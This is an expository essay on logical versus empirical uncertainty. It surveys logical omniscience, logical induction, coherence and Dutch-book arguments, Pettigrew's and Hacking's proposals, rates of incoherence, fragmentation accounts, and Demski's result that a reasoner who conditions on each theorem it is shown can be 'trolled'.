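# Does logical uncertainty need its own theory, separate from empirical uncertainty?

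## Two ways of being uncertain, and what the dispute is about

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows, such as the output of a program whose code it can read, or a distant digit of pi. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about the world that only observation can remove. Since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good raised the problem, writers have noticed that standard probability theory handles empirical uncertainty well but seems to leave no room for logical uncertainty. Some researchers who study the foundations of artificial agents think logical uncertainty needs a new theory. Others think an account of how reasoners with limited computing power learn would already cover it.

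Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but still cannot tell what the output will be. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which the observer has not worked out. The observer could work out the digit by thinking, without observing anything new, but could not work out how the coin fell that way.

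Most practical cases mix the two. *Logical Induction* came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of an agent choosing between quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods of sorting a list. The agent knows that quicksort is usually faster. It could find out which is faster on this particular list by running both, but by then it would already have sorted the list twice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an extreme case in which an agent has no empirical uncertainty left, because it is certain of the one mathematical description that fits its universe, but is still unsure of most of what that description implies.

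### Why the axioms leave no room

Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the probability axioms, so that no set of accepted bets loses for certain. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails is not coherent, because they spend $1.20 to collect $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the usual axioms: no probability is negative, a tautology has probability 1, and if A and B are incompatible then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

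Now suppose a reasoner is certain of A, which might be the axioms of arithmetic, and suppose B follows from A. Then:

A and not-B are incompatible, so P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1.

Since P(A) = 1, P(not-B) = 0 and P(B) = 1.

Neither line depends on whether anyone has found the proof of B. A coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem, however long the shortest proof. The assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian has to be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Their paper opens with the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap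 between primes, they were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. If the axioms of arithmetic settle the conjecture either way, a coherent reasoner sure of those axioms would already have assigned it a probability of 0 or 1, so Zhang's proof could not change that reasoner's confidence.

A weaker axiom would permit ignorance about pi, but the theory would then give no guidance on which probability to assign. According to the encyclopedia, some authors give probability 1 to all logical truths or even all necessary truths, while the basic version covers only the truths of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Under the basic version, with "incompatible" read just as narrowly, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.99 are all equally acceptable for "the digit is odd".

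The standard way to learn from evidence is conditioning, which means discarding the possibilities the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest: P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). A reasoner who is told that a die shows an even number discards 1, 3 and 5 and raises the probability of each remaining face from one sixth to one third. A coherent reasoner cannot learn a theorem this way, because the alternatives already had probability 0 and there is nothing to discard.

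The problem also affects ordinary empirical learning. To condition on an experiment's result, a reasoner has to know how probable each hypothesis makes that result. Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a scale, with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that grows from its axioms and never finishes growing. Someone who has not worked out enough of a physical theory's consequences to know what it predicts does not know where on the scale to put the weight.

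### The separate view and the unified view

On the separate view, logical uncertainty needs principles that a theory of learning from observation does not supply. This view is most closely associated with MIRI. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), wrote that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory of it existed. Demski and Garrabrant ask for a theory that combines logic and probability. MIRI's 2016 announcement gives two examples of what the missing principles should achieve. Before it can run a machine, a good reasoner should recognise that "this machine outputs an odd number" and "this machine outputs an even number" exclude each other, and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It should also give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given remote digit of pi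 is a 7, once it has observed, without proof, that the digits are evenly spread.

The 10% looks like any other learning from frequencies, and MIRI's researchers treated it that way, using a predictor that learns from many small computations to forecast the large ones. The rule about odd and even seems different because it concerns how claims relate to one another. MIRI reported that the methods that achieved one of these properties did not seem to help with the other. So the leading advocates of a separate theory already treat part of the subject as a problem for learning theory, and the remaining dispute is about logical relations.

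On the unified view, one theory of learning under limited computation covers both kinds of uncertainty. The most developed version comes from Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, whose *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out to build a general mathematical theory of agents. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so Kosoy puts limits on computation first among five key problems. She does not list logical uncertainty as a separate problem. An agent with limited computing time will be unsure what many programs output, and the hope is that a good enough theory of how such an agent learns will cover those outputs along with everything else.

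Unification can also run the other way, by extending a theory of logic to cover empirical learning. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the logical inductor, a system of prices on sentences, for mathematics, but they remark that it isn't limited to that use. Some of its basic sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image while others state facts of arithmetic, and it would then do "empirical and logical induction simultaneously". They did not develop the idea. Richard Ngo, in his 2024 essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, likewise treats Garrabrant's kind of induction as a general account of belief. This account keeps subjective degrees of belief but does not require them to obey the probability axioms, since no reasoner with finite computing power could meet that requirement.

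A single algorithm that handled both coins and digits would therefore not settle the dispute. If it worked only because someone had built in a list of theorems and a market that enforces the relations between sentences, defenders of the separate view could fairly say that it relied on logic for something observation could not provide.

### A bad argument about absurd bets

In 2024 a contributor to LessWrong asked in *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* why anyone should find a digit of pi more puzzling than a covered coin. LessWrong is an online forum where much of this research first appears. The contributor was challenging an argument from the forum's introduction to the subject, which purports to show that a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical falsehood leads to ruin. The argument concerns the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) and runs as follows.

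1. The reasoner gives probability 0.5 to the digit being odd and 0.5 to its being even.
2. Let Q be whichever of these is false. Q has probability 0.5.
3. A false statement implies anything (the principle of explosion), so Q implies that the reasoner will win $1 billion.
4. The reasoner therefore has at least a 0.5 chance of $1 billion, and should pay up to $500 million to take the bet.

The contributor then applied the same argument to a coin in an opaque box. Either "heads" or "tails" is false, and if we call the false statement Q, the $500 million appears again. Nobody concludes from this that probability theory can't handle coins, so the argument must be faulty somewhere.

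Write W for "the reasoner wins $1 billion". In the sense in which a falsehood implies everything, "Q implies W" means only that we do not have Q without W. If Q is false the implication is true, and it pays nothing, as one reply in the thread pointed out. To extract a chance of winning from it, the reasoner needs a high probability for Q and for the implication together. The axioms fix how much they yield:

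P(W) ≥ P(Q) + P(Q implies W) − 1.

The $500 million requires P(Q) = 0.5 and P(Q implies W) = 1. Suppose first that Q is short for "the digit is even". Then 0.5 is the right probability for Q, but the reasoner does not know that Q is false, so they cannot use explosion to give "Q implies W" probability 1. They know that nobody has put up a billion dollars, so they give W probability 0. "Q implies W" is then true exactly when the digit is odd, which has probability 0.5. The lower bound on P(W) is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

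If Q instead means "the false one of the two, whichever that is, is true", the reasoner can be sure both that Q implies everything and that Q is false, so the bound is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The argument takes its 0.5 from one reading of Q and its certainty from the other. Every line of the refutation still holds if "tails" replaces "even" and "heads" replaces "odd".

Before anyone has looked or calculated, coherence allows a reasoner who is certain of arithmetic to assign 0.5 to the coin having landed heads, but not to the digit being even. After looking or calculating, a careless reasoner can get into this kind of trouble in either case. Somebody who proves that the digit is odd, accepts that "even" now implies everything, and forgets to lower "even" from 0.5 is committed to the billion. So is somebody who opens the box, sees heads and leaves "tails" at 0.5.

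Another reply in the thread suggested rewriting the axioms to cover only what the reasoner knows a priori, rather than everything it could know given unlimited time. The contributor thought this was obvious and wondered why it was not already standard. The change does allow the reasoner to assign a probability of 0.5 to a logical claim it has not settled. But Garrabrant and colleagues criticized earlier proposals of this sort, which relax the axioms until a proof is found, for leaving open what the probabilities should be before then.

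### Four questions

Even with the explosion argument set aside, uncertainty about the coin might still differ from uncertainty about the digit in four ways: what the possibilities are, what counts as evidence, how to update on it, and how to judge success.

A coin that fell heads could have fallen tails in a consistent world, but no consistent world has a different pi. One participant in the LessWrong thread took this to be the central problem. The contributor answered that nobody constructs a whole alternative world before betting on a coin either. We write down {heads, tails} to record what we do not know, and we can write down {odd, even} for a digit of pi for the same reason. That seems right for a single digit, but it gets harder when claims are connected. The two-item list does not help us find the probability that P = NP (a famous conjecture about which problems computers can solve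 quickly) given that the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and the contributor conceded that questions of this type are more complex.

Observation and reasoning can each provide evidence about both mathematical and empirical questions, so they don't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Cryptographers test whether a huge number is prime by drawing smaller numbers at random and running a check with each. If the number is composite, at least three quarters of the possible draws will expose it, so a composite number survives 50 draws with probability at most 4 to the power of −50. The test therefore provides evidence about a mathematical fact through sampling, though nobody knows a comparable test for the googolth digit of pi. A theory of evidence based only on observation has more trouble explaining how reasoning can support an empirical theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's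 orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not account for. When Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the drift, physicists counted this strongly in the theory's favour. They had learned how the theory related logically to data they already had.

We update beliefs about a coin by conditioning on what we observe. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if a reasoner conditions on one theorem after another, its beliefs can oscillate forever, because no computable set of probabilities is consistent with a rich enough theory and so none of its hypotheses is entirely right. Kosoy describes a similar difficulty in the physical world. An agent can compute only with hypotheses simpler than its environment, so the truth is not among them, and the learning problem is called not realizable. This is some reason to think the difficulty comes from the reasoner's limited capacity rather than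 from anything peculiar to logic. Another reply in the thread raised a difficulty that does seem peculiar to logic. Someone can stop observing a coin while working out what an observation would mean, but mathematical reasoning itself produces new information, which changes beliefs about claims that nobody had set out to check.

The two research programmes differ most plainly in how they define success. The classical test is that no set of bets the reasoner accepts should lose for certain. A limited reasoner cannot pass it, because a bookmaker who has done one more calculation can sell it a bet that pays in no consistent world. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test to require only that no betting strategy a computer can work out efficiently should make unlimited profits from the reasoner's beliefs. Kosoy judges the agent's behaviour instead. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an agent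 as having learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact, and a theory of learning should guarantee that the agent approaches the best behaviour for whichever hypothesis is true. An agent that has wild opinions about remote digits of pi, but whose rewards never depend on them, loses nothing by Kosoy's standard, while by Garrabrant's it loses money to bettors who exploit those opinions.

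## Betting on a digit of pi

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, the statistician L. J. Savage (1967) raised a problem for the theory, which he had done much to build. Someone who has to bet on a remote decimal digit of pi must compute the digit first to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not show it.

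The demand comes from the game by which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined coherence. A Bookie names a price p for some quantity X. A Gambler then picks a number α, which may be negative, and the Bookie receives α(X − p). The price is incoherent if the Gambler can choose an α that makes the Bookie lose in every possible state of the world. Let X be the sixth decimal of pi, which is 2. A Bookie who does not know this might name 4.5, the average of the digits from 0 to 9. If the Gambler picks α = 1, the Bookie receives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 in every state, because the digit is the same in all of them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) point out in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* that every price except 2 is incoherent.

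A Gambler who hasn't done the sum either could just as easily pick α = −1 and lose the $2.50. De Finetti's definition requires only that a winning choice exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Garrabrant and colleagues fix this by counting only betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently. Philosophers and statisticians had been trying other fixes since the 1960s.

### The Statistician's Stooge

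I. J. Good imagined a Statistician with an assistant, the Stooge, who sees all the data and passes on only what the Statistician asked for in advance. This breaks the principle of total evidence, which requires a reasoner to use everything it knows. Seidenfeld and colleagues show how this arrangement would let someone learn a digit of pi by ordinary conditioning.

Their Statistician knows pi to five decimals, 3.14159, and remembers some school geometry. Somebody will choose a point at random inside a circle of radius r, which has area πr². A square drawn inside the circle with its corners on the edge has area 2r², by Pythagoras's theorem, so the chance that the point lands in the square is 2r²/πr² = 2/π. With five decimals of pi, the Statistician can work out that this is about 0.63662, but not whether it is slightly more or less. If someone offers her a ticket for 63.662 cents that pays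 $1 when the point lands in the square, she can't tell whether it is a good buy. It is in fact overpriced by about 0.00002 cents. Because she doesn't know more digits of pi, she is unsure of the probability of an ordinary physical event.

The Stooge centres the same circle, with radius √2, at the origin, so that the corners of the square lie at (±1, ±1). He draws points at random, checks whether both coordinates of each lie between −1 and 1, and reports only "hit" or "miss". The Statistician knows that the target region can be drawn with a ruler and compass, but not which region it is. She treats the chance of a hit as an unknown number θ and starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

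In the example, the Stooge draws 10^16 points, and the proportion of hits is 0.63661977236. (This figure must be invented, because a real sample of that size would usually miss 2/π by a few units in the ninth decimal place, and this one is correct to eleven places.) The Statistician conditions on the result and assigns a probability of more than 0.999 that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π. Dividing 2 by each limit puts π between 3.1415920 and 3.1415930, so he reports that the Statistician's probability that the sixth decimal is 2 is at least 0.999.

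For this to work, the Statistician must not know that the region is the inscribed square. If she knew, θ would be 2/π by geometry, and she could not coherently spread her belief over other values. But the Stooge must know it to tell hits from misses, so one of them always knows the fact that makes the digit certain. Until the Statistician learns how θ is connected to pi, she has an opinion about an unidentified chance and none about pi, and once she learns it, her 0.999 is incoherent again. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that she would need to tell the Stooge exactly which quantity to put in place of the digit, and it is not clear how she could do this without already understanding what she has overlooked.

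The Stooge also doesn't answer the complaint about the amount of computation. The error of a sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so each further decimal takes about a hundred times as many draws. Reaching a probability of 0.999 for the sixth decimal takes several hundred trillion draws, while a patient person with a good series for pi could find that digit on paper. The hundredth decimal would take something like 10^200 draws. Sampling is more useful for quantities that have no easily computed formula.

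The example shows that conditioning on random data can lead to the right digit. But the link between the data and pi came from Pythagoras's theorem and two formulas for area, which somebody had to know before the sampling.

### Possibilities that the bettor has not ruled out

Another repair loosens the logic that the reasoner has to respect. Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 to hold reasoners only to the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". That logic treats "The sixth decimal of pi is 2" as a single unit, so the sentence can have a probability of 0.1. Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 to restrict the rules of deduction, so that logically equivalent sentences need not have the same probability. A bettor could then be surer that the sixth decimal of pi is 2 than that a million times pi, rounded down, ends in a 2, until they notice that the two claims are equivalent.

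Seidenfeld and colleagues object that these rules are still too strict, because a real person's gaps in reasoning need not follow the boundaries of any formal system. Peirce's law illustrates the problem. It is the formula

((p → q) → p) → p,

where the arrow means "if … then". It contains only two letters and the word "if", so Garber's theory requires everyone to be certain of it. Plenty of people who know pi to five decimals would have to stop and think.

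Ian Hacking had proposed in 1967 that the worlds counted as possible should depend instead on the person betting. Under the betting argument, prices are incoherent if some combination of bets at those prices loses money in every possible world. If only logically possible worlds count, the digit is the same in all of them. Hacking counted the personally possible worlds, meaning those the bettor has not yet ruled out by looking, calculating or any other means. Someone who knows only that the digit is one of ten has ten kinds of world left. Prices of 10 cents for a $1 ticket on each digit are then coherent, because no combination of bets at those prices loses in all ten. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can still take the bettor's money, just as one who has peeked at a covered coin can win money from someone who hasn't.

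The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed this idea into a set of rules for learning logical facts. On his account, even the addition rule for probabilities applies to a reasoner only once they notice the relevant logical facts. Suppose a bettor assigns probabilities to three sentences: A is "the digit is 2", B is "the digit is 3", and C is "the digit is 2 or 3". If the bettor hasn't noticed how C is put together, all eight combinations of true and false are open, and any three probabilities are allowed, even a lower one for C than for A. Noticing that C means "A or B" rules out four of the eight. C must then be at least as probable as A and as B, and its probability can't exceed the sum of theirs. When the bettor also notices that one digit can't be both 2 and 3, a fifth combination is ruled out, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

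Pettigrew's example of logical learning is a student who has just been taught truth tables and has to find out whether Peirce's law always holds. The table has four rows, one for each way in which p and q can be true or false, and the law is a logical truth if all four rows end in "true". It would be odd to call the student irrational for being unsure at the start, or for growing more confident as the rows fill up. If the student begins by treating all 16 patterns of results as equally likely, the law starts with a probability of 1/16, because only one pattern has "true" in every row. When the first row comes out true, eight patterns remain and the probability rises to 1/8. It then rises to 1/4, 1/2 and 1 as the other three rows come out true. The probability of four heads rises in the same way for someone who uncovers four coins one at a time and finds heads each time.

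Pettigrew's general claim is that deduction and observation provide different inputs, but both eliminate possibilities that the reasoner had left open. The reasoner then conditions in the usual way. If this is right, the student needs no special rule for logic, at least as long as nobody else is choosing which rows to show.

One complication is that the reasoner may have no opinion about the very thing a calculation reveals. Suppose a bettor gives probability 0.4 to a remote digit being prime, 0.5 to its being even, and 0.8 to its being one or the other, and has never considered whether it might be both. A calculation then shows that it is not both. There is no sentence to condition on, so Pettigrew has the bettor work backwards to probabilities for the underlying cases that would produce the three opinions:

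| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and even | 0.1 | 0 |
| Prime only | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| Even only | 0.4 | 4/9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 2/9 |

The bettor deletes the first case and divides the others by 0.9. "Prime" falls from 0.4 to 1/3, "even" from 0.5 to 4/9, and "one or the other" from 0.8 to 7/9. Philosophers call this superconditioning. A bettor who plans to respond in any other way can be led to accept a series of bets, some before the calculation and some after, that together lose money in every world the bettor had considered possible.

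Deleting cases does not always explain how a discovery supports a theory. Einstein's discovery about Mercury's orbit would rule out only worlds in which general relativity is true and the drift is absent, and those already had probability 0. To explain why the theory gained support, we need to give the physicist a separate opinion about the sentence "general relativity entails the drift", as Garber had suggested. Learning that sentence can raise the theory's probability if the physicist's earlier opinions connected the two.

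### What a digit is worth

Seidenfeld and colleagues complain that none of these proposals comes with a theory of decision. A theorem that Good published in 1967 answers this complaint for Hacking's version. It concerns someone who will later choose whichever option has the highest expected value. If getting information takes no time, effort or money, this person expects to do at least as well by getting it and conditioning on it as by ignoring it, and better if it might change the choice. Otherwise, the information is worth getting when the expected improvement outweighs what it takes to get it.

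Suppose a bettor wins $10 for naming the right digit and considers all ten equally likely. A guess is worth $1 on average and a computed answer is worth $10, so the computation is worth up to $9. If the prize is only $1, the computation is worth at most 90 cents, and a bettor who would have to spend $5 on it should guess. This calculation makes the allowance for the cost of thinking that Savage asked for. The same reasoning can be used to criticise laziness. Pettigrew, who has taught the elementary laws of logic for years, would have no excuse for being unsure of one, while a beginner might reasonably not spend an hour deriving it.

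Savage's worry about paradox partly remains, because working out whether a calculation is worth the effort is itself a calculation that takes effort. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) acknowledge this regress in their theory of thinking, and accept that at some point a reasoner must pick an option without having weighed the effort of picking it.

The time and effort that thinking takes also offer a new way to explain how the coin and the digit differ. An agent with unlimited memory and instant, effortless reasoning would need neither to work out the digit, so Good's theorem would require it to know every digit of pi, but it would still have to go and look at the coin. Pettigrew concludes that such an agent should be logically omniscient but need not know every empirical fact. For everyone else, both kinds of knowledge take time and effort. Lopez-Wild (2026),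 in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, defends a Bayesianism built on the mathematics of what can be computed, as a way to describe more realistic agents. For the bettor, though, the relevant limit is time and effort, because every digit of pi is computable and a limit on what is computable would not by itself excuse not knowing one.

Many Bayesians defend the original theory as an ideal that people can only approximate. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, replies that "ideal" could mean that the theory ignores limits of time and memory, as a physics problem ignores friction. Ignoring those limits makes the work easier but is no reason to accept an absurd result. "Ideal" could also mean that the theory describes a person who never breaks a rule of rationality. But rationality doesn't require anyone to carry out every possible calculation, any more than it requires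 them to count the jellybeans in every jar.

Dogramaci nevertheless has doubts about replacing logically possible worlds with a person's own possibilities. The criticism is of a view similar to Hacking's, which the philosopher Robbie Williams had proposed. A student might understand a proof and be certain of its premises, yet not believe its conclusion. The student seems irrational, but can always reply that, for them, the conclusion might be false, so they have broken no rule. Similarly, someone who gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.3 seems to have made a mistake, since the total is 3, but a charitable observer could say they think the digit might be several digits at once. If every apparent violation can be excused like this, the theory places no constraints on what anyone believes. Seidenfeld and colleagues raise much the same objection to Hacking's proposal, asking what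 remains of the old distinction between coherence and incoherence.

Pettigrew answers that deduction determines what a person has ruled out, whatever that person's opinions are. The resulting change in confidence is a separate process that can go wrong. A reasoner who has worked through a proof and still has a confidence of 0.5 in the conclusion has broken the rule. That seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on there being a fact about which possibilities a given piece of thinking has removed, and Pettigrew deliberately leaves that question to others. The rules apply only after a bettor has learned something about the digit, and they don't explain how a calculation gets the bettor to that point.

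Dogramaci prefers to base the rules on knowledge. A reasoner must be certain of a claim only if they have considered it, or ought to have, and are in a position to know it. Nobody is in a position to know a remote digit of pi without a calculation, so the bettor may be unsure of it only until the calculation is done.

### Measuring how incoherent a bettor is

Seidenfeld and colleagues propose keeping the original standard of coherence, conceding that anyone unsure of a digit of pi fails to meet it, and asking how badly they fail. Someone who rounds a coherent set of probabilities to two decimal places may end up with prices that do not add up to 1, and so may someone who rounds to ten. De Finetti's test classes both as incoherent, though the person who rounds to ten places is plainly closer to coherent.

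Their measure divides the amount a Gambler can be sure of winning by an amount at risk. In a three-horse race, for example, a Bookie might be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket on each horse that pays $1 if that horse wins. The Gambler sells the Bookie all three tickets for $1.20, pays out $1 whichever horse wins, and keeps 20 cents. The Bookie has put up $1.20, so the guaranteed rate of loss is 0.20/1.20, or one sixth.

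An incoherent Bookie may have to go on quoting prices, and the measure can be used to find the ones that do no further harm. Suppose someone asks for the price of a new ticket that pays nothing if the first horse wins, $1 if the second wins and $2 if the third wins. The Bookie can multiply each payment by the price already quoted for that horse and add up the results:

0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2.

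This has the form of an expected value, but the "probabilities" in it add up to 1.2. Seidenfeld and colleagues call it a pseudo-expectation. They prove that, for prices like these, quoting any price between 80 cents and $1.20 does not increase the rate of loss. If the three original prices had added up to 1, only quoting the expected value would avoid increasing it.

The same theorem covers a bet on the third horse against the first, with the bet void if the second wins. The usual formula for conditional probability gives a price of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5, which never increases the rate of loss. They conclude that "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule!"

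Horses differ from digits in one respect that matters here. The theorem assumes that each price is acceptable on its own, and the only trouble is that they do not fit together. With a mathematical fact, a single price is already incoherent unless it is exactly right. For these cases Seidenfeld and colleagues use a neutral measure, in which the amount at risk is simply the size of the stake. If the true value is a constant c and the price is P(X), the rate of incoherence is

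|c − P(X)|.

The Bookie who priced the sixth decimal of pi at 4.5 has a rate of 2.5. Someone who gives probability 0.1 to "the sixth decimal is 2" has a rate of 0.9.

Seidenfeld and colleagues then return to the random points in the circle, this time without the Stooge. The reasoner knows that the region is the inscribed square, and therefore that the chance of a hit is 2/π, but still spreads belief about that chance evenly from 0 to 1. This is incoherent, since 2/π is one particular number, and the reasoner's expectation of 0.5 has a rate of incoherence of about 0.137. The reasoner watches the points fall and updates by Bayes' rule as if the starting beliefs were coherent. After 10,000 points, the expectation is typically within about 0.005 of 2/π. They prove that, with probability 1, the beliefs converge to the true value and the rate of incoherence falls to zero. This holds whenever the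 starting beliefs exclude no possible value and each value implies a different pattern of hits.

So a reasoner can learn a mathematical constant by the standard method, without hiding anything from themselves. This supports the unified view, and the result is similar in form to the guarantee Kosoy wants from a theory of learning.

The measure is less useful to a bettor who has to name a price now. For a mathematical fact, the rate of incoherence is the size of the error, so bettors cannot calculate their own rate without knowing the digit. Someone who guesses wildly and gives 0.99 to "the sixth decimal is 2" scores 0.01, far better than the 0.9 scored by someone who sensibly gives it 0.1. The convergence again depends on having an experiment whose results reflect the number, like the geometric one for 2/π.

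Elga and Rayo find another difficulty in basing decisions on incoherent beliefs. A pianist can describe the same finger as "the second from the left" or "the fourth from the right". If beliefs need not be coherent, pressing a key with that finger may have a different expected value under each description, and it isn't clear which one the pianist should act on. Likewise, someone may value a ticket at 10 cents when it is described as a bet on the sixth decimal of pi, and at 30 cents when it is described as a bet on the last digit of a million times pi, rounded down.

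### Information the bettor already has

All these proposals treat the bettor as missing a piece of information. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that in the hard cases the person already has the information but cannot access it.

Some apparent failures of logic are really gaps in vocabulary. Someone outside in a T-shirt may say they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, while being sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, because they don't know that the two temperatures are the same. Schwarz's harder case is a poor chess player who makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two. A friend then explains that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, which leaves only two replies, and that both allow mate. The player already knew each of these facts. Schwarz describes the problem as "one of access, not ignorance".

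The chess example is meant to challenge the explanation that the player made the mistake because they had not ruled out a world in which the move was safe. The player would have immediately rejected a world where the bishop could not reach that square, and every other candidate as well. The sixth decimal of pi raises the same problem. A bettor who thinks it might be 7 cannot point to any line of the calculation that might come out differently, and would probably get each line right if asked.

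Pettigrew has a partial defence. The account needs only a list of the combinations of true and false that the reasoner has not eliminated, not a picture of what an impossible world would be like. Such a list is enough to set prices and revise them, but it does not explain why the chess player failed to see the mate, which is what Schwarz wants explained.

Elga and Rayo base their theory on people's access to what they know. They imagine two people trying to solve a crossword entry of six letters that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and would spell it correctly in an essay, but only one of them fills it in. To describe the difference, Elga and Rayo give each person a table instead of a single set of probabilities. Each row pairs a situation with the probabilities that guide the person in that situation. The frustrated solver has one row for working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind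 and another for working on it without. Each row is coherent on its own, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the row for their current situation. The idea that beliefs come in separate fragments like these goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker.

They have a formal reason for using more than one set of probabilities. It would be natural to require a reasoner to respect every obvious entailment and excuse them from the rest. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, which obviously entails A₃, and so on, respecting each step means that

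P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ).

It follows that P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), however many steps separate them. A calculation of a digit of pi is a long series of obvious steps. A bettor who has a single set of probabilities, respects every step at once, and is certain of the starting point has to be certain of the digit. With a table, the reasoner can respect each step in the rows where they are attending to it, and no row has to contain the whole series.

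Thinking then consists of moving attention from one sentence to another. Dr Watson is offered a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

At first sight the sentence might well be true. Watson looks at the opening bracket and sees that it is true exactly when S is. The last bracket is true exactly when W is. The middle bracket rules out S and W both being true, so the whole sentence is a contradiction, and he declines the bet. In the model, each shift of attention gives Watson a small batch of logical information, and he conditions on it in every row of the table. He also chooses where to look next by expected value.

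Elga and Rayo thus keep the familiar rule for updating, but they have to add an account of which facts become obvious when a person attends to a sentence. They admit that their simple version still requires too much of people. A card player may know that the chance of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52 and of the ace of hearts 1/52 without having worked out that the chance of an ace or a heart is 16/52. Their model would require the player to know this already, once "ace" and "heart" are in mind.

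Critics also doubt that fragments are the right unit. Schwarz observes that people can usually combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, which a division into fragments does not explain. The stored information may be badly indexed, or in a format that is hard to convert into the one the task needs. Schwarz isn't sure that any simple general theory of access exists, since the facts may depend on how a particular mind stores information. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) argues against Stalnaker's way of combining fragments with the idea that mathematical ignorance is ultimately ignorance about language.

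This objection is awkward for the view that logical uncertainty needs its own theory. A theory that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences can describe a bettor's prices, and even make them sensible, while leaving out the retrieval and calculation that would improve them. Defenders of the view can answer that the bettor has to name a price before doing the calculation, and that a theory of access would not determine which price to name.

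The unified view can no longer easily compare working out a digit to uncovering a coin, because better access to what the bettor already knows could reveal the digit but not the coin. However, Kosoy's definition of learning doesn't depend on that comparison. It is based only on how well an agent acts, so it treats ignorance and lack of access as the same failure. By that definition, the crossword solver has learned to spell "dreamt" for writing essays but not for solving crosswords.

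The word "access" also fits a remote digit of pi poorly. The chess player needed only a few remembered facts to see the mate. The 87,653rd digit comes at the end of a calculation with a vast number of intermediate results, which the bettor has never had in any form. The bettor has a procedure for computing the digit but lacks the time to run it, and the unified view attributes the difficulty to that lack of time.

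## A mathematician shown a selection of proofs

Pettigrew's student could condition on each row of a truth table because nobody was choosing which rows to show. Mathematicians usually meet theorems in an order that somebody has chosen, if only by deciding what to try to prove next. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Abram Demski showed that if a reasoner conditions on each theorem as it arrives, someone can push its confidence in an open conjecture as high or as low as they like by choosing which theorems to show it, even if all of them are true. Demski calls this person a troll.

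### Doubling the odds

Let A be the twin prime conjecture, and suppose the reasoner starts with P(A) = 1/2. Let B be the claim that a particular remote digit of pi is odd. The reasoner has not computed the digit and gives B a probability of 1/2 whether or not A is true. The troll has computed it and knows that it is even, so B is false. Since a false statement implies anything, "B implies A" is a theorem, and the troll shows it to the reasoner.

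The theorem rules out only the case in which B is true and A is false, which had a probability of 1/4. Of the remaining 3/4, A accounts for 1/2, so

P(A given "B implies A") = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

The odds on A have gone from 1:1 to 2:1. A second digit raises them to 4:1, or a probability of 4/5, and a third to 8:1, or 8/9. After n digits the probability is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1). Ten digits therefore raise it above 0.999, even though the digits have nothing to do with primes.

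To lower the reasoner's probability for A, the troll picks a true claim C about a digit and shows that A implies C. This rules out the case in which A is true and C is false, which halves the odds on A. Three such theorems lower the probability from 8/9 to 1/2, and three more lower it to 1/9.

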